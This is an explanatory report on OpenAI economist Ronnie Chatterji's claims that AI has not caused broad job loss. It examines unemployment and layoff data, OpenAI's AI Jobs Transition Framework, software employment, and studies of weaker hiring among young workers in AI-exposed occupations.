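# Ronnie Chatterji on AI, jobs and entry-level workers

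## Chatterji's role and his view that broad job loss has not appeared

Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji is an economist at Duke University and the first chief economist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He studies innovation and entrepreneurship, but spent much of the 15 years before joining OpenAI moving in and out of government. He was a senior economist on Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and later served as chief economist of the Commerce Department, acting deputy director of the National Economic Council, and White House coordinator for the CHIPS and Science Act, a $52 billion program to rebuild semiconductor manufacturing in the United States (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI appointed him in October 2024. He holds that AI has not yet caused broad job loss and that a job's exposure to AI is a poor guide to whether it will disappear, but he worries about people who are just starting their careers.

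Chatterji said in iCapital's *The Bridge Ep 018, Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI*, an interview from the summer of 2026, that he built his team in three groups. One studies the job market, another studies how companies adopt AI, and the third studies what he calls the AGI economy, meaning economic questions that the usual tools don't fit. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Much of the team's work uses OpenAI's own records of how customers use its products. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), for instance, ranks business customers by how much text the company's models produce per active user. Such figures measure AI use, and for the state of the job market Chatterji mostly cites the same government statistics as everyone else.

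OpenAI sells the technology whose effects Chatterji assesses. It earns more when employers buy its products, and it does not want the public to see them as a threat to their livelihoods. This conflict of interest is a limited problem for his claim about unemployment, because readers can check that claim against data produced independently of OpenAI. It matters more for findings from private usage records, because the company collects and analyzes those records and decides whether to publish them.

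*AI exposure* is the share of an occupation's work that AI could technically do or speed up. It does not measure job loss. A technology is a *substitute* when it replaces a worker's labor and a *complement* when it makes that labor more valuable. The same tool can be both. For example, software that drafts contracts may make a senior lawyer more productive and leave the junior who used to write the drafts with less to do.

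The *unemployment rate* is narrower than it sounds. US statisticians call a person unemployed only if they have no job, could start one, and have looked for work in the past four weeks. They then divide the number of such people by the labor force, which is the employed and the unemployed together. Someone who gives up looking, or who sits out a bad year in graduate school, drops out of the calculation altogether. A graduate who wanted an office job and took shifts in a café is employed. The gap can be large for the young: Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that adding people who say they want a job but fall outside the official definition raises recent graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points. (Even on that wider measure, they found no statistically significant increase in the summer of 2026.)

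### What he has said, and when

On September 4, 2025, Chatterji gave a talk to the OpenAI Forum, the company's community for outside experts and users. The transcript, OpenAI's *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (2025), contains his clearest early account of which work was most at risk. He described jobs that people can do remotely, with little contact with colleagues or customers, and that consist of analyzing structured information and reporting the result in a fairly standard form. He mentioned telecommunications, retail, IT and call centers. He reasoned that human interaction matters less in a remote job, so an AI system's inability to provide it is less of a disadvantage. He hoped that people in these jobs would take on new tasks or move to other careers, but thought this would take effort from workers, employers and government.

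That same day, OpenAI had announced certifications in AI skills and a jobs platform to match workers who have those skills with employers who want them. Chatterji presented the two products as a supply-side remedy. Training would enlarge the pool of people who can use AI well, and OpenAI would act as a "market maker" between them and employers. He conceded that similar matching schemes had often failed elsewhere and that what it means to be fluent in AI keeps changing. The new products had no track record yet. The arrangement would also have OpenAI sell the technology, test the people who use it and run the marketplace where they look for work.

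That September, Chatterji also published *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) with OpenAI colleagues, the Harvard economist David Deming and others. The team used automated classifiers to analyze a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer product. In about a year, messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total to more than 70%, though the number of work messages also grew. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and writing was the most common use at work. At a Semafor summit in October, Chatterji took the findings as a sign that AI was "more of an accelerant to what you're doing, rather than a substitute," according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers*.

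Chat logs are limited evidence for that conclusion. They record what people ask for, and most people who ask about work presumably have jobs. They cannot show whether a firm turned away an applicant because its existing staff could cover the work with ChatGPT's help. The consumer sample also leaves out company accounts, and company use has since changed. OpenAI reports that by June 2026, Codex, its agent for multi-step tasks such as writing and checking software, generated 64% of business customers' combined Codex and ChatGPT output. Agents produce more text per task than chatbots do, so the figure overstates how often people use them. Still, people's requests for advice in 2025 are weak evidence about workplaces that hand over whole tasks in 2026.

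According to Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), Chatterji said in February 2026 that AI had not yet delivered the gains companies expected because employees gave it tasks that were either too small, such as using a chatbot as a search engine, or far too big. That summer, he told iCapital that one of his two main worries was a "capability overhang", the gap between what the models can do and what people do with them. This complicates his view on jobs, because if most workers use only a fraction of what AI can do, the absence of mass layoffs is partly due to low use and is a weaker guide to what will happen once the gap closes.

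His best-known remarks came on June 30, 2026, at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, in a conversation with the bank's chief economist, Philip Lane. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) had already introduced the company's AI Jobs Transition Framework with the same warning against reading exposure as a forecast of displacement. Chatterji made the point with a story about his father, reported in The Star's *AI won't be substitute for human workers, OpenAI economist says*. His father was also an economist, and in 1985 his job was highly exposed to the personal computer. He had been running regressions with punch cards on a mainframe, but the PC let him run them at his desk and over time made him more productive. Chatterji said the predicted collapse in software jobs "really hasn't happened to the same extent people were predicting."

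Some headlines overstated what Chatterji said at Sintra. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears* presented him as refuting the fear outright. In the article itself, he said that US unemployment is below 5% and that Europe isn't seeing unemployment caused by AI, but that neither fact is much comfort to a recent graduate who can't find a job. The Star's headline has a similar problem. Chatterji said that exposure to AI doesn't *have* to mean substitution, which leaves open the possibility that AI will substitute for some workers.

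The iCapital interview is the fullest statement of his view, and it appears to be his latest substantial one on jobs as of early December 2026. It dates from August 12, 2026, the date on OpenAI's announcement of its Enterprise Signals report, which Chatterji says in the interview was released "today". He said the unemployment rate had "stayed very low" and that, given this, "a lot of the predictions about that really haven't come to pass." He also allowed for "a little bit of softening in key parts of the job market", and singled out people early in their careers. He expects AI will eventually be able to do some jobs entirely, again naming remote work and rote tasks, though "it's not going to happen right away."

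### The claim against the aggregate data

Unemployment is low, and the predicted job losses have not appeared in the headline figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of unemployment as high as 20%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the US rate at 4.1% in October, with 165,000 jobs added. Professional and business services, which includes much of the office work thought to be at risk from AI, was among the sectors that grew. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) reported that hiring stalled and payrolls slipped the next month, although unemployment stood at 4.0%. The two figures can move in different directions because the unemployment rate comes from a survey of households and the payroll count from a survey of employers. A loss of 6,000 is well within the employer survey's margin of error.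 The stall in hiring deserves more attention because it hurts people who are looking for work, even if those with jobs are unaffected.

Layoff data also give some support to the view that broad job loss has not appeared. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That averages about 5,000 a month, and the total is roughly 0.14% of the 148 million US jobs that OpenAI's framework covers. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, so the AI boom may so far have created more jobs than companies say it has eliminated, though mostly for different people.

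The layoff count could be too high or too low. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that some of these layoffs look more like attempts to free up cash for AI investment or to undo over-hiring from the pandemic. But the count misses jobs that employers decide not to fill, and human resources executives say AI's effects are more evident there.

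In their brief, Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer (a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics) and Karsen Wahal offer a better test than the overall unemployment rate. They sort workers into five groups by the AI exposure of their occupations and follow unemployment in each. If AI were destroying jobs on a large scale, unemployment should have risen faster in the most exposed group. Since 2022 it has instead risen by about the same amount in the most exposed fifth (0.77 percentage points) as in the least exposed (0.85 points).

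Evidence from employers fits this. The same brief cites Census Bureau data in which only 5% of firms say AI has affected their headcount, with gains and losses equally common. It also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey in which 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed headcount or improved productivity. A large Danish study found that workers' tasks had changed but their jobs, hours and pay had not. Firms that adopted AI grew their employment by 10% over the following two years, but they might well have grown anyway. OpenAI found that, among US public companies, adopters hold more assets, employ more people and invest more in research than other firms.

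The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, has been tracking AI's effect on jobs since 2025. Its researchers study whether the occupational mix, meaning the share of all workers in each occupation, is changing unusually fast and whether the changes line up with AI. The first report appeared in October 2025, which the lab counted as 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) summed it up as showing no discernible disruption to the broader labor market. According to the Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but the difference was modest and had begun before AI was widespread at work. The lab's analysis of October 14, 2026, as described in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), found no connection between its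 measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. The repeat result is more telling than the original because AI had improved enormously in the intervening year. It still doesn't rule out an effect, and the lab itself had said in 2025 that the question needed better data.

All this evidence supports Chatterji's claim as he words it, but it doesn't disprove Amodei's warning. That warning is about the next several years, so an unemployment rate from 2026 can't refute it.

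### How a calm total can hide losses

There is a simpler reason for caution, and it is arithmetic. When one group's unemployment rate rises, the national rate rises by roughly that increase multiplied by the group's share of the labor force:

change in national rate ≈ group's share × change in group's rate

Suppose that young people in highly exposed occupations make up 2% of a labor force of 170 million, and that their unemployment rate jumps from 6% to 11%. This would do them serious harm, putting 170,000 more of them out of work, but it would raise the national rate by only 0.1 percentage points, about as much as the rate moves in an ordinary month.

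Sorting workers by exposure, as the Stanford (SIEPR) brief does, is of limited help because a fifth of all workers is still a very large group, mixing 23-year-olds with people who have held their positions for decades. The household survey also assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so graduates searching for a first job don't appear in any exposure group. The brief acknowledges that AI could be creating pockets of disruption that aggregate data don't easily reveal. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) describes the best-known candidate, a fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations, but presents the finding as descriptive and not as proof that AI is the cause.

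Job gains can also offset job losses. The labor economist Guy Berger distinguishes net from gross effects in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026). He is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, and just as confident that it will cause a great deal of churn, with falling wages and costly moves for the affected workers. Such churn can leave the unemployment rate unchanged, as when a bookkeeper loses her job in the same month that an unemployed electrician finds one at a data center.

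Some of the damage may never show up as unemployment, because a worker who stays in a job for lack of alternatives still counts as employed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) looked at how often people find or switch jobs, as well as how many are out of work. Since the arrival of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, the rates of finding and switching jobs have both fallen further for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for other groups. What those workers do within their jobs has also changed noticeably more, which is very close to Chatterji's description of work being reorganized "underneath the hood".

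## Why he says exposure to AI does not predict job loss

Chatterji makes different arguments with his two examples at Sintra. In the story of his father's personal computer, the technology is a complement, because faster regressions left more time for everything else an economist does. The story leaves out keypunch operators, who put data onto punch cards and for whom the new machine was a substitute. Including them still fits Chatterji's point, since both jobs were exposed and had very different futures, but it makes the story less optimistic than his version.

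In his software example, AI makes code cheaper to produce, and customers may buy so much more of it that employers need as many developers as before, or more. "People in San Francisco call it Jevons paradox," he said, according to PYMNTS. "It's just a downward sloping demand curve." The name comes from William Stanley Jevons, an English economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would raise Britain's total use of coal. The argument depends on a condition Chatterji included, "if demand is elastic." For total employment to rise, sales must grow by a larger percentage than the price falls. Nearly every demand curve slopes downward, but far fewer meet this condition, so his description of the paradox undersells how much it requires.

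### What happened to software jobs

Total employment of software developers supports his view. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), the economist James Bessen put the number of US software developers at a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives a lower count of 1.7 million developer jobs for 2025 and projects 10% growth by 2035.

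Bessen gives the same explanation as Chatterji. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 through 2025, but real software output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year. When output grows faster than output per worker, the number of workers has to rise.

This doesn't quite prove that cheaper code created the jobs. Customers may have wanted more software even if it hadn't become cheaper. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases its projection on new demand from AI, robotics, connected devices and security, so the AI boom may be creating work for developers regardless of its effect on the cost of code.

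Growth in coding jobs has slowed despite the record total. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto estimated what would have happened to coding jobs if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce. This separates a slump in the industries that employ coders from a change in demand for coders. They found that coder employment was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT, and that industry slumps didn't explain the difference. So there may be fewer software jobs than there would have been without AI. Crane and Soto leave open whether demand for coding is elastic, but they think a large response is more likely in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products.

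Job postings offer some of the best evidence that exposure to AI is a poor predictor of job loss. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, postings between May 2022 and May 2026 fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI. But in the last year of that period, the most exposed occupations generally rebounded most, even though their exposure scores were the same. Software postings rose by almost 15% from February 2025 to mid-2026, while postings overall fell by 7%. Software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, however, and senior roles made up most of the latest increase.

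The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), offer another explanation for why developers have kept their jobs. They describe software work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering working software that someone is accountable for. They argue that AI speeds up the writing, but the other two layers are hard to automate. If they are right, AI saves less labor than the speed of its coding suggests, and demand for software doesn't have to grow as much to keep developers employed.

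### When cheaper work means more work

Some made-up numbers show how much depends on demand elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price. Suppose AI cuts the labor needed for each unit of a service by 10%, and the price also falls by 10%. The total labor needed is then:

new labor = new output × new labor per unit

With an elasticity of −1.5, customers buy 15% more and employment rises by 3.5% (1.15 × 0.90 = 1.035). With an elasticity of −0.4, they buy only 4% more and employment falls by 6.4% (1.04 × 0.90 = 0.936). AI is equally capable in both cases. Employment stays level at an elasticity near −1 (about −1.1 for a change this large).

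The example favors the optimistic case because it assumes the price falls as much as the labor requirement. If wages are half of a firm's costs, a 10% saving in labor lowers the price by about 5%, and the break-even elasticity moves to about −2.2. It moves further if the firm keeps some of the saving as profit.

Elasticity can also change over time. Bessen points to textiles, where falling prices raised demand enough to increase employment for more than a century, even as machines took over most of the labor. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had enough cloth, and lower prices no longer raised demand much. He thinks the same could happen to software if people stopped wanting new or better products, but he doesn't expect it soon.

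A more serious problem for the Jevons argument is that more demand for a service may not create more jobs, because AI may do the extra work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated labor market in which AI workers apply for jobs alongside humans. With an elasticity of 1.5 (ignoring the minus sign), well above break-even in the simple example, unemployment still rose by 7.2 percentage points. At 4.0, it rose by only 0.7 points, because firms grew enough to put AI into new positions without replacing their staff. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts.

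### How the AI Jobs Transition Framework works

Alex Martin Richmond, a labor economist on Chatterji's team, wrote OpenAI's AI Jobs Transition Framework, which brings these ideas together, and Chatterji wrote the foreword. Kollmeyer's article, *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, credits Chatterji with the line that exposure alone is "too blunt a measure", but it comes from the report's key takeaways. His foreword is more cautious than her headline. He writes that businesses and labor markets adjust more slowly than AI improves, so economists must avoid both "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact." He also says broader disruption is still possible.

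*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) starts by calculating each occupation's theoretical exposure, which is the share of work time spent on tasks that large language models could affect, either directly or with added software. The ratings of which tasks are exposed come from a 2023 study coauthored by OpenAI researchers.

She then considers *human necessity*, meaning whether the work needs a person even where AI could do the thinking. The reason can be physical, as with nurses; regulatory, as with judges; or relational, as with teachers. Court reporters, for example, rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but most jurisdictions require a human to certify each transcript. Richmond doesn't count a general preference for dealing with people, so customer service representatives don't qualify.

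To estimate demand elasticity, she gave one of OpenAI's language models a profile of each occupation and asked it how much more of the occupation's output customers would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10%. The model rated demand for the work of graphic designers and software developers among the most elastic and demand for the work of firefighters among the least.

She sorts 921 occupations with three questions. If AI can't do much of the work, the job goes into the group with less immediate change. If it can, but demand is likely to grow enough to make up for the labor saved, the job may grow. If demand is unlikely to grow enough, the result depends on human necessity. Jobs that still need a person will be reorganized, possibly with fewer workers, and the others are at higher risk of automation. The example occupations in the table come from OpenAI's summary of the report.

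| Group | Share of US jobs | Example | Theoretical exposure | Realized exposure | Change in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | Data-entry clerks | 90.0% | 23.8% | +0.3 points |
| Will reorganize | 24% | Lawyers | 67.1% | 14.9% | +0.3 points |
| May grow with AI | 12% | Personal financial advisers | 72.4% | 22.7% | +0.3 points |
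| Less immediate change | 46% | Electricians | 27.4% | 6.4% | +0.6 points |

The middle two rows show why Richmond thinks exposure isn't enough to predict job loss. The jobs that may grow are more exposed on average than the jobs that will reorganize. The economist David Autor makes a similar argument from the history of automation. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing the real impact of automation on jobs*, he describes an "exposure paradox". Equally exposed occupations change in completely different ways depending on whether automation removes their routine or expert tasks.

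OpenAI later extended the framework to Europe in *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity*, which it published on June 29, 2026, the day before Chatterji spoke at Sintra.

### Checking the groups against data

Richmond's first check uses ChatGPT records. *Realized exposure* is the share of an occupation's task time that is exposed to AI and where AI use has been observed. In the highest-risk group, realized exposure is 23.8%, while theoretical exposure is 90.0%. Richmond takes the gap as a sign that factors besides AI's technical ability limit adoption, and she says the higher use in at-risk jobs supports her groupings.

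That support is weaker than it looks, because ChatGPT use and the amount of work AI could do are both much higher in the riskiest jobs than in the least exposed ones. Dividing realized exposure by theoretical exposure accounts for this and gives fairly similar figures for the groups: 26% for the high-risk jobs, 22% for those that will reorganize, 31% for those that may grow and 23% for the rest. Use mostly follows theoretical exposure, the measure Richmond wants to improve on.

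Because OpenAI doesn't know its users' occupations, Richmond calculates the realized figures by comparing each task's share of work-related ChatGPT use with its share of working time across the economy. A task counts as fully realized if the two shares match, so a score of 23.8% doesn't mean that workers use AI for 23.8% of their time. If everyone doubled their use of ChatGPT, the scores would stay the same because the shares wouldn't change. It would help to measure future growth against the current level, as Richmond plans to do.

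Her second check is unemployment. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, the rate rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of the three more exposed groups and by 0.6 points in the least exposed one. This agrees with the Stanford brief's comparison by exposure and counts against treating exposure as a forecast of job loss. But it doesn't show that the framework is a better forecast, because the jobs Richmond considers most at risk and the jobs she thinks may grow had the same increase. It may be too early to see a difference between them.

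Unemployment is a limited test. Like the Stanford brief, Richmond sorts unemployed people by their last occupation, so it misses first-time job seekers. Unemployment figures also don't measure changes in pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared occupations with high and low observed use of Anthropic's Claude before and after 2023. They found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth where use was high, concentrated among the lowest earners. If that result holds up, some exposed workers are losing out on pay while keeping their jobs.

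### Where the method is weakest

Much of the sorting depends on elasticity, which has the least evidence behind it. Richmond acknowledges that the values are a language model's approximations and doesn't offer them as a substitute for causal evidence. She calls them largely consistent with published research where a comparison is possible, but the model's figures for teachers run from −0.3 to −0.45, while the published estimate she cites is −0.72. Her chart of the estimates ends at 1.8 in absolute value, so no occupation would reach break-even if wages were half of costs, as in the example above.

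Data on what customers buy would be better. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, is a step in that direction. It found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. But estimating an elasticity would require evidence on how much more clients buy when a particular service gets cheaper.

Sources disagree about where software developers, Chatterji's main example, fit in the framework. Richmond ranks demand for their work among the most elastic, which under her rules points to the group of jobs that may grow, and Kollmeyer's article puts software engineering in that group. OpenAI's summary, published eight days after the article, instead lists developers among the jobs that will reorganize, a group defined by demand that doesn't grow enough to absorb the productivity gains. Whether the framework supports what Chatterji said at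 Sintra depends on which placement is right. The underlying job descriptions may not settle this, because they come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and Crane and Soto found that its task list for software developers makes them look as though they do only a little coding.

The usage data are also incomplete, because they cover only consumer use of ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Chatterji's 2025 study of ChatGPT conversations was also limited to consumer use. OpenAI released much more detailed data in *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, but these also cover only consumers.

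Records of use also don't settle whether AI is a substitute or a complement. At an OpenAI Forum event, recorded in *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data* (2026), Richmond said that in her own job she can assign an analysis to Codex, but she then has to check it before sending it to Chatterji, and that checking is a new task. She wasn't sure whether to call this automation.

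Richmond acknowledges other limits. She treats an occupation as a collection of separate tasks, but automating one task can make the remaining ones more valuable, so she may be overstating the risk of substitution. Adoption could also come in sudden jumps once AI can handle enough of a job. Her method leaves out most effects on wages and on other occupations. She also warns that AI could eventually make some work so cheap and abundant that even elastic demand wouldn't protect employment, which she considers a potentially critical part of its long-run effect. She says the four groups show where pressure may appear first and are not forecasts of job loss, so the 18% figure doesn't mean that 18% of jobs will disappear or that the other 82% are safe.

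### What OpenAI proposes for each group

For jobs at higher risk of automation, Richmond wants early-warning systems, retraining and help moving into work that still needs people. For jobs that will be reorganized, she suggests staffing standards and professional guidance to protect workloads, service quality and workers' autonomy. The proposal is notable because it comes from a company that sells AI to employers, and staffing standards could limit how far those employers cut their payrolls.

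Where AI may create jobs, he favors building capacity and changing how governments buy services and how insurers and public programs pay for them. He reasons that cheaper counseling, for example, won't lead to more counseling if a fixed budget limits how many sessions a patient can have. For the least exposed jobs, he mainly proposes better measurement and continued monitoring.

Better measurement would help with all four. Richmond asks governments to invest in it. Outside OpenAI, the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas has also called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect economic data in real time, according to The Argument. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that AI's effects may appear in hiring, entry-level opportunities and wages before they appear in layoffs, so an early-warning system that tracked only unemployment among experienced workers would miss those early effects.

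## Entry-level workers: his concern and what the data show

Chatterji told iCapital that his concern about AI and the job market is for people looking for their first job. Experienced workers can use AI to complement what they already know. He gave himself as an example, saying he knows enough economics to ask ChatGPT good questions and works much faster with it. His children haven't studied economics at a high level, and he would rather they learn how to think than ask ChatGPT for an answer.

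He also worries that AI could lead firms to hire too few junior workers. Law firms, consulting firms and private equity firms take on young analysts and train them to become the next generation of leaders. If AI does the analysts' work, a firm can save money now by hiring fewer of them. Years later it will have fewer people to promote, but it can hope to poach senior people whom its competitors have trained. Each firm therefore has a reason to cut junior hiring further than is good for the profession as a whole. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that AI could do 95% of what he did there as a junior staffer under Bill Clinton. But he says he wouldn't be the person he is without that work and the mentorship that came with it.

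Chatterji is more tentative about whether AI is already hurting entry-level workers. He said there is some evidence that the early-career job market is softening, but the studies "go back and forth". When the interviewer asked if we are certain that AI is affecting recent graduates, he answered, "We're not certain." He praised the Canaries study as "really well done" and said it would be a mistake either to dismiss such evidence or to rely on it too heavily before there is more research.

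### What the Canaries study found

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford use records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for other employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings from the same study that Richmond's framework draws on, and then compare employment by age. The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* reports six facts:

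1. There is no sign of economy-wide job loss from AI. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones. The authors find nothing similar among experienced workers.
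3. The gap is widening. On the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025.
4. Reduced hiring accounts for the gap. The rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen, and by at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.
5. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where they mostly use it as a complement, employment is flat or rising.
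6. Base pay has changed little by comparison, though the records leave out bonuses and equity.

The 19% figure is easy to misread as a fall in employment. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds actually fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed workers had kept pace, their employment would be at 1.10 times its starting level, but it is at 0.89:

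0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

That is 19% below the level needed to keep pace. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and some of that growth may come from people who would otherwise have taken more exposed jobs. A graduate who becomes a physical therapist instead of a programmer widens the gap by lowering employment in the more exposed group and raising it in the other. The 19% figure therefore measures how far employment in the two groups has diverged, and overstates how many jobs young people have lost.

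The fifth fact is the paper's most direct evidence that AI is involved. It comes from Anthropic's records of conversations with its model Claude, which separate uses that automate work from uses that complement it. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher. This association shrinks steadily with age. Among workers over 40, complementary use is associated with slightly higher employment.

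The researchers suggest that AI substitutes for codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and mentorship. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. This matches Chatterji's account of his own work. However, when the researchers account for education, the link between tacit knowledge and job growth for experienced workers holds up, but the link between codified knowledge and weak entry-level growth does not.

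### The authors' own cautions

In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write that they "cannot yet answer" definitively whether AI is the cause.

Education is one reason. Employment growth for young workers was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. When the authors control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference falls to 9 points and is only weakly significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, it falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. If graduates are struggling for some unrelated reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimates are better. But if AI is good at what colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.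 The authors treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range.

Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, but they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline only reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 are harder to dismiss, because exposed occupations had returned to their old relative position by November 2022 and then kept falling.

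The ADP sample may not represent the country, either, because it has too many large firms and too many workers in exposed occupations. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, and could be zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. Most of the difference is in education, health care and public administration, and recent changes to the survey's population weights may account for part of it. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of 21 and 23 points. These sectors include law, consulting and private equity, so the evidence is strongest for the kinds of firms Chatterji is worried about.

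### Interest rates, remote work and other explanations

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) blame interest rates. They are economists at Google, which, like OpenAI, sells AI. Using more than 238 million US job postings, they found that openings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT came out. They also doubt that employers could have reorganized around AI so quickly. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT for large companies.

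They explain why a general hiring slump would look like a problem specific to the young. Suppose an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year it hires nobody and lays off nobody. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them. They also found that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel, which supports this explanation.

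The Stanford researchers replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). Iscenko and Curto Millet cite a 2020 study of how interest rates affect different kinds of work, which found that easily automated work is sensitive to rates. The Stanford researchers use the same study's data to show that AI-exposed occupations are on average *less* sensitive than others, since the most sensitive include construction. They concede that the data are coarse and don't distinguish young workers from older ones. On the aging argument, they report in the August revision that a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and less exposed occupations are more alike in how much they rely on new hires.

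They conceded more on timing. When they controlled for changes in each firm's overall employment, the decline in exposed occupations became notable only in 2024, so factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier drop. A later start makes AI a more believable cause of what followed, because employers had more time to adopt it. But the estimates with these controls became more sensitive to technical choices in the August revision, so the 2024 date is uncertain. The better argument against interest rates as the cause is that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

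Tucker (2026), in the Census Bureau working paper *You’re (not) Hired*, examines the same question using government records that link employers to their workers. Among workers aged 22 to 24, employment in the most exposed fifth of industry-and-state groups fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. Employment in less exposed industries was stable. Tucker estimates that monetary policy explains up to a quarter of the relative decline. AI and other factors would account for the rest.

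The Census records are independent of ADP's, so an unusual sample of firms can't fully explain the Stanford result. But Tucker measures exposure by industry, so a bank's receptionists and analysts count as equally exposed. Tucker also finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. That timing is hard to reconcile with the 2024 start in the Stanford reply, and one could object that companies couldn't have adopted AI so fast. Some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

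David Deming, who worked with Chatterji on the study of ChatGPT conversations, thinks remote work is more likely to be responsible. He says in Gaines's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that beginners are harder to train remotely, so employers filling remote jobs prefer experienced people. Controlling for remote work shrinks the Stanford gap only from 18 points to 15, but the Stanford researchers acknowledge that Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job postings, found that remote work explains much more. The two causes are hard to separate because many jobs people can do from home are also highly exposed to AI. Chatterji has said that remote analytical work is the most vulnerable.

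Another approach is to study companies that buy AI. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched payments to AI vendors with employment records for 21,559 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months, and as a heavy adopter if its early spending per employee was in the top third. Over the next two years, entry-level headcount at heavy adopters rose by 12% relative to similar firms that hadn't adopted yet. Light adopters had no detectable change in total headcount. The University of Chicago economist Anders Humlum told Gaines that this is the opposite of what you'd expect if AI were replacing entry-level workers.

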